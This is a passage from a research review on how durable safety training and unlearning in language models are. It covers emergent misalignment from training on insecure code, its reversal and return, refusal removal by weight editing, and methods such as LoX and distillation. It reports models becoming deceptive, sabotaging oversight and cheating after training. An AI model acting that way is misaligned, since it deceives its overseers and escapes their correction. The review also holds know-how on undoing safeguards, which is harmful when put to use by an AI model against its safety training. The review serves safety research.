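| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% | 24% | 27% |
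| Phi 4 (14B) | 76% | 78% | 40% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% | −12% | 1% |
| Average | 84% | 84% | 11% | 4% |

On average, 84% of the safety gain survived later training, whereas safety training erased nearly all of an earlier gain in helpfulness. Retention values above 100% or below zero may be noise. The averages are fairly reliable, because Plaut repeated every run with three random seeds and scored each model with a different evaluator from the one that rated its training data.

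The restraint that β imposes applied equally to both stages, so it cannot explain why the first stage changed the models far more than the second.

#### Why agents may differ from chatbots

In a chat, safety usually means refusing a harmful request. A refusal and an answer differ from the first word on, so training a model to answer can weaken its refusals directly. Most ToolEmu tasks, by contrast, are legitimate requests that an agent can carry out safely or carelessly. Refusing can even be dangerous, as when a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building. An agent that checks the records before it acts can get full marks for both safety and helpfulness.

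Plaut hypothesises that safety and helpfulness overlap in this setting, so a model trained for safety may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. Training for helpfulness would then change it little. The training data are compatible with this, since helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated across the transcripts (R² = 0.01). Choosing the more helpful transcript therefore did not systematically mean choosing the less safe one.

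This explanation is incomplete, because the same lack of correlation should have protected helpfulness from safety training, and it did not. Across all the training sequences, models also lost more helpfulness the safer they became (R² = 0.77). Training on both aims at once gave a result on the same trend line, even though the data contained transcripts that were both safe and helpful.

A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much. The models were already fairly helpful before Plaut trained them, so helpfulness training had little to add. However, safety training had made them less helpful, and the helpfulness training recovered only a little of that loss. Plaut doubts that the training was ineffective but has not ruled it out. Longer runs and higher learning rates would help to settle this, since 84% is the share left after one fixed amount of training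 and does not show how many more steps would remove the rest.

### When emergent misalignment appears

Training on a narrow subject can also produce bad behaviour far outside it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

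Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each open model on insecure code for about 40 steps of 128 examples each, then gave it 240 unfinished sentences to complete. They compared each one with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure version described threatening the person with a gun.

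Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did so with only one. The table shows the last checkpoint at which each affected run was statistically indistinguishable from its secure copy.

| Model | Last safe step | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
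| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was still aligned after 8 steps, when it had learned nearly all of the coding task, but was misaligned after 40. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model would have learned.

The rows are not a ranking of how durable the models' alignment is, because Schreiber and Goldstein chose a separate learning rate for each model. Changing only the random seed moved the last safe step for Qwen3-235B from 24 to 12. A test with more prompts might also have detected the change sooner.

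Evidence suggests that the change begins before ordinary tests detect it. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure copy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a similar warning sign in GPT-4o. An internal feature that they link to toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while measured misalignment was still zero.

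OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance. Like early stopping, this suggests that the model's weights have to change less for it to learn the task than for it to become broadly misaligned.

Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of the effect. The correlation depends mainly on models with more than 200 billion weights, and GPT-4o's size is a third-party estimate.

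RL can cause the same problem. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned. In a more realistic case, models learned to cheat on real programming tasks to get a high reward. They showed no broad misalignment on the main test, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### How quickly good answers reverse it

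Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure coding answers and fine-tuned it on correct answers, with four examples per step. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. After 35 steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% were misaligned. Reversal therefore took 140 examples, about 2% as many as the original training.

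After a longer run, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the model trained on health advice. The researchers suggest that data from the original subject reverse more of the original training, while data from another subject mainly suppress its spread to other topics. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

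The researchers attribute the speed to the many kinds of character, including malicious ones, that the model learned to represent in pretraining. A model acting like a malicious character is more likely to produce bad code or advice, so training on such output strengthens the character and its other habits. Artificially increasing the activity of the toxic-character feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it in misaligned models made them less misaligned. If one shared feature controls much of the behaviour, a few steps on almost any good data could weaken that feature.

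#### A confounding effect of answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution about very fast reversals. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice, switching between the two about every 700 steps. Misalignment fell sharply after only five steps (40 examples) of safe advice, and another round of risky advice did not bring it back.

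They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Much of the apparent recovery had therefore depended on the difference in length. The model may have changed its answering style in a way that hid the misalignment, as pirate training hid the backdoors in the Llama sleeper agents.

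This means that a count of 5 or 35 steps may measure how quickly a model changes its style of answering, so tests of reversal should match the good and bad answers for length and form. It does not refute the OpenAI result, which comes from a different model and two different kinds of good data.

### Whether the misalignment returns

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues, who had trained a small Qwen model to cheat, also studied how well the removal of emergent misalignment lasts. They started with a version of GPT-OSS-20B trained on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. SFT on general safety examples lowered this rate to 3.6%. When they trained the model on insecure code again, the rate rose to 9.6% after 500 examples and 17.4% after 6,000.

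Insecure code would also teach the behaviour to a model that had never had it, so a rise in misalignment does not prove that the behaviour was only suppressed. Comparing the methods is more informative, because every model received the same insecure code. After suppression with GRPO, a form of RL that compares several answers to the same prompt, misalignment stayed below 1% through 6,000 examples and reached 3.2% after 18,000. It stayed near zero after PEARL, the researchers' variant of GRPO, which makes the model continue from the openings of misaligned answers and rewards it for recovering. PEARL trains later parts of an answer as well as its first few words, so this result fits the idea that shallow safety training is easy to undo.

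Training on harmless reasoning examples barely revived the misalignment in the models treated with GRPO or PEARL, but it had a somewhat larger effect on cheating. GPT-OSS-20B had learned to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers, and after suppressing this behaviour, the researchers trained it on 6,000 reasoning examples. Its cheating rate rose from 6.0% to 11.5% when the behaviour had been suppressed with SFT, from 6.3% to 12.7% with GRPO, and from 1.7% to 3.8% with PEARL. These rates are all well below the original model's 26.1%, measured before it was trained to cheat, so part of the rise may be a return to its usual susceptibility to hints.

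Preventing the misalignment from forming can also fail if training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in internal features associated with misalignment while the model learns the narrow task. With additional epochs of training, misaligned behaviour gradually reappeared, even under a strong penalty. It also reappeared when the researchers froze every layer after the one where they applied the penalty, so its return did not require changes to those later layers.

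### How far the later training data reach

Much of the variation in these results depends on how much the later data change the model's outputs on the prompts where the safety behaviour appears. Training a model on its own answers hardly changes its outputs. Training it on answers to requests it would have refused changes its refusals directly, provided that what it learns generalises to harmful requests.

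Schreiber and Goldstein's second dataset, reckless medical advice, is much closer in subject than insecure code to test questions about harm and safety. All 12 models trained on it became misaligned on those questions, compared with 28% of the runs on insecure code. The misalignment appeared on average 39% of the way through training, and no model could learn 90% of the medical task without becoming misaligned. Early stopping could not separate the task from the misalignment because learning the task meant learning to endanger people. Dishonesty on general factual questions, which are further from the medical data, appeared in only seven of the 12 models and usually much later.

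#### Measuring reach with gradients

Similarity of subject is only a rough guide, because insecure code has no obvious connection to violent threats. To look for one, Reddy and colleagues collected some harmful answers to ordinary questions from two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples.

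In the Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example had more gradient overlap with the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Gradient overlap can therefore reveal links that are not visible in the text, but it works better in some models than in others. The measurements come from models that were already misaligned, so they help explain the effect but do not show that anyone could have predicted it.

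Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, studied the opposite case, in which a model keeps decisions that its new developer wants to change. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with LoRA to apply looser or stricter rules for removing medical misinformation and hate speech. Most datasets had 1,500 examples. Two epochs of training changed only 12% to 64% of the decisions that conflicted with the new rules, depending on the model and the rules.

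The decisions that stayed the same were mostly those that the training examples influenced least, as estimated from gradients. In six of the eight conditions, a changed decision had a higher estimated influence than an unchanged one at least 85% of the time. In one condition, where the training set was small and unbalanced, the estimate did no better than chance at distinguishing the two. Fine-tuning that directly opposes a behaviour on some inputs can therefore leave it intact on other inputs that the training barely affects.

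#### From chat to agents

Developers often do safety training on single questions and answers, so the effect of chat data on agents' behaviour matters. Plaut's four models had poor initial safety scores, which suggests that such training does not automatically extend to tool use.

Training on conversations can reduce harmful behaviour by agents if the data is suitable. *SIGMA* (2026) trained a model only on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas. The model's average rate of harmful behaviour on Agentic Misalignment, a test for agents, fell from 79.1% to 3.8% with SFT and to 9.0% with RL. SFT on another carefully selected safety dataset lowered the rate only to 27.2%.

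The content of the training signal made a large difference even when the format stayed the same. *SIGMA*'s RL normally combines two rewards, one based on a general specification of good behaviour and the other on criteria written for each prompt. With only the prompt-specific reward, the model did less harm on a second agent test, AgentHarm, but hardly improved on Agentic Misalignment. With only the general reward, it did more harm on AgentHarm than before training.

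## Measurements of distance and change in the weights

Researchers can compare the weights of two versions of a model, such as those before and after a behaviour was removed, and test whether the change predicts how easily the behaviour returns. They usually measure the change by weight distance, the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. This is easy to calculate for training that has already happened, but the theoretical bounds on step counts use the distance to the point where training will settle, which nobody knows in advance.

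### Forgotten images that come back

The best evidence that this distance matters comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about 11 million weights to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then applied several existing methods to make it forget 500 of its 5,000 aeroplane pictures. They chose unusual pictures because a network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has trained on that picture.

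The network was small enough to retrain from scratch without the 500 pictures, which provided an exact standard for forgetting. The retrained network labelled slightly under half of the pictures correctly. Several of the forgetting methods also brought accuracy on them down to around 50%.

The researchers then trained all the networks on the remaining data for ten epochs, or about 3,900 steps at a batch size of 128. The retrained network stayed at about 50% on the forgotten pictures. Networks treated with some of the methods rose to nearly 100%, although the training data contained none of those pictures. Recovery was weaker when the researchers used new photographs of the same kinds of object instead of the original training data.

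A common test of the networks' outputs did not detect this. The test, a membership inference attack, uses a network's loss on a picture to predict whether the picture was in its training data, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple version of the attack was 52.2% accurate on the retrained network and 51.6% accurate on one treated with SCRUB, a method whose effects were among the easiest to reverse.

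### Weight distance and linear mode connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights only a short distance. Methods that shrink the weights during training had moved them further and were harder to reverse. They report no correlation coefficient and ran each method once. Their evidence is a ranking of about a dozen methods by accuracy after a fixed amount of training, which is not enough to convert a distance into a number of steps.

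The researchers also tested linear mode connectivity, which concerns the straight line between two models in weight space. For models with weights θ_A and θ_B, the points on this line are

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_A + t θ_B, with t between 0 and 1.

Two models are linearly connected if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises above the weighted average of the losses at its two ends. A rise above that average is called a barrier.

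A high barrier separated the original network from the one retrained from scratch, but no barrier separated the original from the network treated with SCRUB, which suggests that SCRUB had adjusted the original solution only slightly. The more resistant methods also produced barriers.

Linear connectivity has been tested less as a predictor in language models. Cheng and Amiri (2025, *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*) fine-tuned language models to forget facts about fictional authors. They found smooth paths between two models that had forgotten the same facts with different random seeds, for three of the four methods. They did not connect the altered models to the original or train them to relearn the facts, so their results do not test the prediction.

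### Measurements in language models

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a pattern like the one in image classifiers. Its method, REPO, trains a language model to stop producing toxic text. REPO changed the weights substantially more than DPO or a related method called NPO, and its effect was harder to reverse. However, REPO also acts directly on the model's internal representations, so it is unclear how much of the difference in reversibility is due to the larger weight change and how much to the training objective.

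*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a predictor that also accounts for how the data to be forgotten relate to the data to be kept. Its experiments show that a model's apparent resistance to relearning can depend on the test. Some models seemed resistant when trained only on the data to be kept, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the training also included the forgotten data. Training on both was the most effective attack against every unlearning method tested.

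A model can also appear resistant because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge, and measured structural change separately for the hazardous material and for general text. Versions with large changes on general text recovered little of the knowledge because they had stopped working properly, while those with large changes only on the hazardous material recovered a lot. The RMU version, for example, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy.

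Among the 11 versions, those that changed more on the hazardous material tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65). This result is not directly comparable with the image results, which seem to contradict it, because change was not measured as weight distance and recovery was measured as accuracy gained since the removal. A version that never lost the knowledge has nothing to regain, which would by itself produce part of the correlation.

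The location of an edit may matter less than its size or the data used in later training. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) suppressed a memorised secret by editing different parts of a small test model, then trained the model on the secret again. The secret returned after one to three steps for every edit, compared with two steps for the unedited model. Fifty steps of training on related text without the secret did not bring it back.

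### A behaviour that returns while the edit stays in place

A behaviour can return even if training reverses almost none of the weight change that removed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) showed this by directly editing the weights of five language models to remove refusals, then fine-tuning the models on ordinary instructions.

The edit relies on a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. To find it, the researchers subtracted the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If d is this direction, scaled to length one, and W is a matrix that writes into the model's internal activity, the edited matrix is

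W′ = W − d dᵀ W.

The matrix can then no longer write anything along d. The rest of its output is unchanged.

The researchers trained all the weights for 1,024 steps of SFT, with 256 examples per step. They estimate that 0.1% of the examples contained a refusal, or about 260 examples, one every four steps. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After SFT |
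|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% |

On average, SFT undid 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour. The same SFT raised the average refusal rate of unedited models only from 90% to 94%, so the edited models were mostly regaining a behaviour they had before the edit.

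To see whether training had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the matrices wrote along d. They calculated

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖),

which is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if writing along d is back to its original strength. The average was 0.4% over all 20 runs, but these include runs with RL and runs with a second edit that made answers shorter. For refusals under SFT, the average was about 1.0%, and no run exceeded 2%.

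#### What the near-orthogonal update means

The row vector dᵀW lists how strongly each input to the matrix W pushes the output along d. Removing refusals sets the entries of this vector to zero or makes them smaller. Fine-tuning could restore the old entries or write different ones.

Fine-tuning changed the list. Across all runs, the updates along d were on average 2.9 times as large as those along random directions. But in the models where the edit had removed d completely, the new entries had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the original ones, so the update was almost at right angles to the change that would have reversed the edit. A separate calculation over the full matrices showed that training cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit in any run.

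The model must therefore have regained its refusals in some other way. It may have used existing mechanisms that did not depend on d, or responded to different inputs. Glass and colleagues did not identify how the refusals returned, and they measured only the two kinds of matrix that contained the edit. They also did not remove d again after fine-tuning to check whether the restored refusals still depended on it.

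This explains how the distance to a solution can be much shorter than the distance back to the original weights. It also means that checking whether an edit is still present cannot show whether its effect on behaviour has survived.

Across the 20 runs, recovery of the behaviour correlated only weakly with ρ (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). This is not strong evidence that the two are unrelated, because ρ hardly varied and the runs combined two behaviours and two kinds of training. The large gap between 69% and about 1%, rather than this correlation, rules out simple reversal.

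These results also don't refute the link between distance and resistance, because Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far a model had moved before relearning began, while ρ measures how much of an edit later training reversed. The refusal results even offer slight support for the link. Qwen and SOLAR received a gentler edit, which usually changes the weights less, and Qwen regained 85% of the refusals it had lost while SOLAR regained all of them. The Llama models received the full edit and regained 44% to 62%. However, the models also differ in other ways, so the size of the edit may not be the reason.

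The training data, which contained few examples that opposed shorter answers, may account for some of the difference between the two edited behaviours. On average, 73% of the effect of the edit for shorter answers survived SFT, but the three Llama models kept the whole effect and SOLAR lost all of it.

RL left 98% of the refusal edit's effect in place. It ran for about 420 steps at a tenth of the SFT learning rate, so it could move each weight by at most about 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for SFT. The researchers warn against treating this result as a comparison of the two training methods.

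### Moving the weights further on purpose

If distance is a cause of resistance, increasing it should make forgotten material harder to recover. Siddiqui and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- **Weight Distortion** adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains the network on the data to be kept. For 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network a distance of about 66 (0.02 × √11,000,000).
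- **Weight Dist Reg** trains on the data to be kept while rewarding distance from the original weights.

Both were much more resistant than the existing methods on the main task. The next table compares Weight Distortion with ordinary training with weight decay on the remaining data. It gives accuracy on the forgotten pictures before and after ten more epochs on that data.

| Epochs of forgetting | Weight decay: before | After | Weight Distortion: before | After |
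|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 61% |
| 10 | 95% | 99% | 53% | 61% |
| 30 | 78% | 94% | 53% | 61% |
| 100 | 42% | 66% | 46% | 59% |

One epoch with noise produced more resistance than 100 epochs of weight decay, but it left the network less accurate on new pictures. After relearning, its accuracy was about 90%, compared with 93% for the network that had 100 epochs of weight decay. In general, the methods that produced the most resistance had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

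Weight Dist Reg no longer prevented relearning when the researchers used the same settings on a network with nearly twice as many weights. They suspect that the settings were unsuitable for the larger network. Without a measurement of the distance in that network, the failure could mean either that the method did not move the weights far enough or that distance did not prevent relearning.

A third method trained the network to have a high barrier between its new and original weights. It created the barrier but moved the weights only a short distance, and it was less resistant than the other two methods. The researchers therefore consider distance the more reliable predictor of resistance. However, the barrier method resisted well on a dataset with 100 classes.

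Distance cannot be the cause by itself. Rearranging a network's hidden neurons along with all their connections leaves its function and relearning speed unchanged, but the new weight vector can be far from the original, and there may be a barrier between the two. Moving the weights helps only if it disrupts what supports the behaviour. Random noise does this, but it also damages other abilities, which the network then has to relearn. The experiments changed distance and damage together, so they show that the combination works but not that distance alone would.

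### Extending the safety update

The direction of the change can matter more than its length. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tried to make safety training more durable by pushing the weights further in the direction that safety training had already moved them. Their method needs no additional training. It takes the difference ΔW between each weight matrix before and after safety training and splits it into components, ordered by size. It then adds an extra portion of the largest ones:

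W_new = W_base + ΔW + α × P_k(ΔW).

Here P_k keeps the k largest components, and α controls how much of them to add. In the main experiment, k was 6 and α was 1.25.

The researchers gave Llama-2-7B safety training with DPO on 65,600 examples and then fine-tuned it on five datasets. Three were harmless, one contained 100 harmful examples, and one used ten examples to give the model an obedient new identity. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

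| Later training data | Ordinary safety training | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Obedient identity | 84% | 42% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

LoX deliberately increased how far the weights moved, and safety lasted better in all five cases. But moving them further was not better in itself. Extending the whole update moves the weights further than extending only its largest components at the same α, yet it protected the model less and made its outputs meaningless at lower values of α.

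The gains were smaller, absent or reversed in other settings. For a Llama model trained on only 22,500 safety examples, LoX raised compliance after the obedient-identity training from 69% to 81%. In Mistral-7B, it lowered compliance after Alpaca training by only three percentage points. At the highest learning rate used for the mathematics problems, 0.0001, LoX did no better than ordinary safety training after one epoch and did worse after two. The study measured safety after fixed amounts of training, so it does not show how many extra steps an attacker would need.

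Perin and colleagues also measured how much of the model's total change from its base weights still lay in the main safety directions after fine-tuning. Among four models with different amounts of safety training, those in which this share fell least also lost the least safety. The measurement requires the fine-tuned weights, so it can only describe damage after it has happened.

The researchers plotted the rate of compliance across a two-dimensional slice of weight space to explain why LoX works. The original safety-trained model lay in a narrow safe region, and LoX moved it to a wider one, further from the boundary where the model starts to comply. Similarly, in the one-parameter example, a larger starting logit makes removal take longer even though the behaviour rate looks the same. LoX may therefore work by strengthening the safety behaviour, and the greater weight distance may be a side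 effect.

### Flatness around the altered model

A related approach looks for weights around which small changes have little effect. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applies sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to models that are supposed to forget something. In its usual form, SAM replaces a loss L(θ) with

max L(θ + δ) over all changes δ of length at most r.

Training then lowers the loss at the current weights and at the nearby weights where it is highest. In practice, each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. When the loss measures how well the model has forgotten, this makes forgetting less sensitive to small weight changes.

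SAM and other smoothing methods slowed relearning in language models, but their advantage shrank as relearning continued. This is to be expected, because these methods prepare a model for small changes to its weights, and enough training produces larger ones.

The protection can also fail when the new data are unrelated to the forgotten material. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a test in which researchers used SAM with NPO to remove a set of facts. Benign training then raised the model's score on those facts from 15% to 58%. The researchers chose the training settings for maximum recovery and did not try to preserve the model's other abilities, so the result is better evidence that the knowledge remained than of what ordinary fine-tuning would do.

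SpecDef raises curvature to make the attacker's training unstable, which doesn't conflict with using flatness to keep the forgetting stable. A single measurement of curvature therefore can't predict the number of steps unless we know which loss it describes and which learning rates the attacker can use.

### The same answers from different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that resistance depends on the weights as well as the outputs. The paper used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce another model's output probabilities.

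In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the oracle. The first student began with the weights of the bilingual model and the second with random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the oracle.

The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that began with the bilingual weights learned Korean quickly, while the one that began with random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never seen Korean. The order was the same at every learning rate they tested. A second experiment, in which the models relearned multiplication and division, gave the same result.

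Because the outputs matched so closely, the differences in speed must have come from the weights. But the experiment varied more than distance. The new student's random starting weights also contained no trace of Korean, and nothing in its training required it to learn any.

The same approach worked when the teacher was a model that had merely suppressed the unwanted ability. A student with random starting weights learned to copy the wanted behaviour, and it then relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than its teacher did. It also resisted relearning better than models treated with SAM or RepNoise.

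#### Partly damaging the old weights

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights by a chosen amount. Their method, UNDO, first suppresses the unwanted ability and then changes the weights to

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N,

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network. The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. When α is 0, the weights don't change. When α and β are both 1, the model starts again from random weights.

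More damage gave more resistance but required more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining required. This gradual relationship is better evidence of a causal effect than a ranking of unrelated methods, because the researchers varied one setting of the same procedure. However, a larger α also meant more distillation, so the effect can only be attributed to damage and repair together.

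In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the researchers argues that robust forgetting requires enough damage to the weights, though that damage does not guarantee it. The amount required probably depends on the model's size, how long it trained and the ability being removed. On this view, most forgetting methods fail because they hardly change the weights, so later training only has to reconnect the ability to the model's outputs.

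This argument is about erasing an ability so that a determined attacker can't restore it. It applies less directly to safety training, where the aim is to preserve a behaviour. LoX made safety training more durable without first damaging the model.

### Weight norm

Little is known about whether the norm of a model's whole weight vector predicts how many steps a change will take. None of these studies compares step counts for otherwise similar models that start with different norms.

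Lee and colleagues come closest to deliberately changing the size of the weights. In most of their UNDO experiments, β was 0.1. With α at 0.6, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the usual initial scale, so most of the change is shrinkage. They also report that shrinking the weights without adding noise can be effective. However, they attribute the benefit to widespread damage, and distillation changes the weights again before relearning begins. The result therefore does not show that a finished model with small weights is harder to change.

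*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also combines shrinkage with noise, by repeatedly mixing a model's weights with random ones. The mixing is meant to slow gradient descent by raising the condition number, which for a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A higher condition number could slow relearning regardless of the weights' norm, and the noise also makes the effect of shrinkage hard to isolate.

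The SpecDef results show no simple relationship either, since enlarging some weight matrices sometimes made harmful fine-tuning faster. The weight decay comparison in the fifteen-backdoor study used runs too short to be informative.

Rescaling a network's weights can also change both norm and distance without changing the network's outputs. Dividing the distance by the original norm, as the REPO study does for each block of the network, makes models easier to compare but does not remove this problem. A useful test of weight norm would need a separately tuned learning rate for each version of the network.

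## Experiments that change what is learned in pretraining

Researchers can't learn how durable a disposition formed during pretraining is from model organisms that acquire their behaviour at the end of training. They have to pretrain several models that differ in one respect and give them all the same later training, as in the studies that poisoned pretraining data. Such comparisons can also include a model trained without the material being studied. They are the best available test of the common expectation that what a model learns first and for longest is hardest to remove.

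### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states this expectation mathematically. It proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more data.

In this argument, a language model is a program for compressing text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The training loss is the average number of bits per token, up to a constant factor, so learning to predict a dataset is equivalent to learning to compress it.

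Ji and colleagues then consider a model that compresses several datasets at once. They represent each dataset as a tree whose branches are the possible continuations of a text, and assume that the model captures the tree perfectly down to a depth that increases with its size. Its probabilities for the pooled data are an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|).

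Here D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the much smaller set of alignment data, which shows the behaviour the developer wants, and D₃ is a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data. Under the theorem, adding a little of D₃ to the other two sets changes the compression of D₂ more than that of D₁, by a factor proportional to |D₁|/|D₂|.

Suppose there are one trillion tokens of pretraining data and one billion tokens of alignment data, and the constant of proportionality is one. The factor is then 1,000, so if the new data changed the average loss on the alignment data by 0.5, they would change the loss on the pretraining data by only 0.0005. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

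### What the theorem leaves open

The inverse relation also follows from a shorter argument, which exposes an error in the theorem. Before the new data arrive, the pooled probabilities are the best possible predictions for D₁ and D₂ together. A small move away from an optimum leaves the total loss unchanged to first order, so

|D₁| × (change in loss on D₁) + |D₂| × (change in loss on D₂) = 0.

The sizes of the two changes are inversely proportional to the sizes of the datasets, as Ji and colleagues conclude, but the changes must have opposite signs. The theorem gives them the same sign because its proof drops a term as large as the one it keeps. The paper is also inconsistent about what the sign means. By its definition, a higher "normalised compression rate" means better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse compression.

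Under the corrected relation, new data that damage the alignment behaviour would slightly improve the model's predictions of pretraining text, which is a kind of elasticity. But the relation doesn't imply that new data usually cause such damage. The theorem assumes that the new data are statistically independent of the pretraining and alignment data, and in that case the corrected calculation gives a slight improvement on the alignment data. The assumption fails in the most important case, harmful fine-tuning, because the harmful data directly contradict the safety data.

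The theorem also does not account for the learning rate, the optimiser or the order of training. It compares the ideal compressor for one pool of data with the ideal compressor for a slightly different pool. A real model is trained on the alignment data last, so it may be close to an optimum for those data and far from the optimum for the pool. In that case, the share of tokens in each dataset no longer determines how strongly the model retains what it learned from that dataset. Even a correct theorem of this kind would describe how far the predictions eventually move, but not how many steps the model takes to get there.

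### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, called resistance, is that a model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour more easily than away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama models for one epoch and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones, and vice versa.

Training from a later checkpoint back to an earlier one gave a lower loss than training in the opposite direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 from the third checkpoint back to the first and 0.235 from the first to the third. Some of the gaps were much smaller, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the two directions use different answers, and an earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict. The later checkpoint has also been trained for longer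 on the same kind of data. Either difference could produce the result even if the model has no tendency to return to its pretrained state.

The second prediction, rebound, is that more thorough alignment training reverses faster. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores than the others, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models were again close to their pretrained behaviour.

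More thorough training does not always speed up reversal. In experiments by Ham and colleagues, models with more safety training were less harmful after fine-tuning on partly harmful data, though the advantage shrank as the share of harmful data grew.

Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. A simpler explanation than elasticity is that larger and better-trained models learn more from each example. The effect also appeared, and grew with size, when the researchers trained on negative examples first and positive ones second. This fits faster learning in either direction, although elasticity could also explain it if the pretrained behaviour lies between the two extremes. The scores could also have levelled off because they were close to their limit. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking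 whether each curve flattens at the base model's score.

### Pretraining on text about AI

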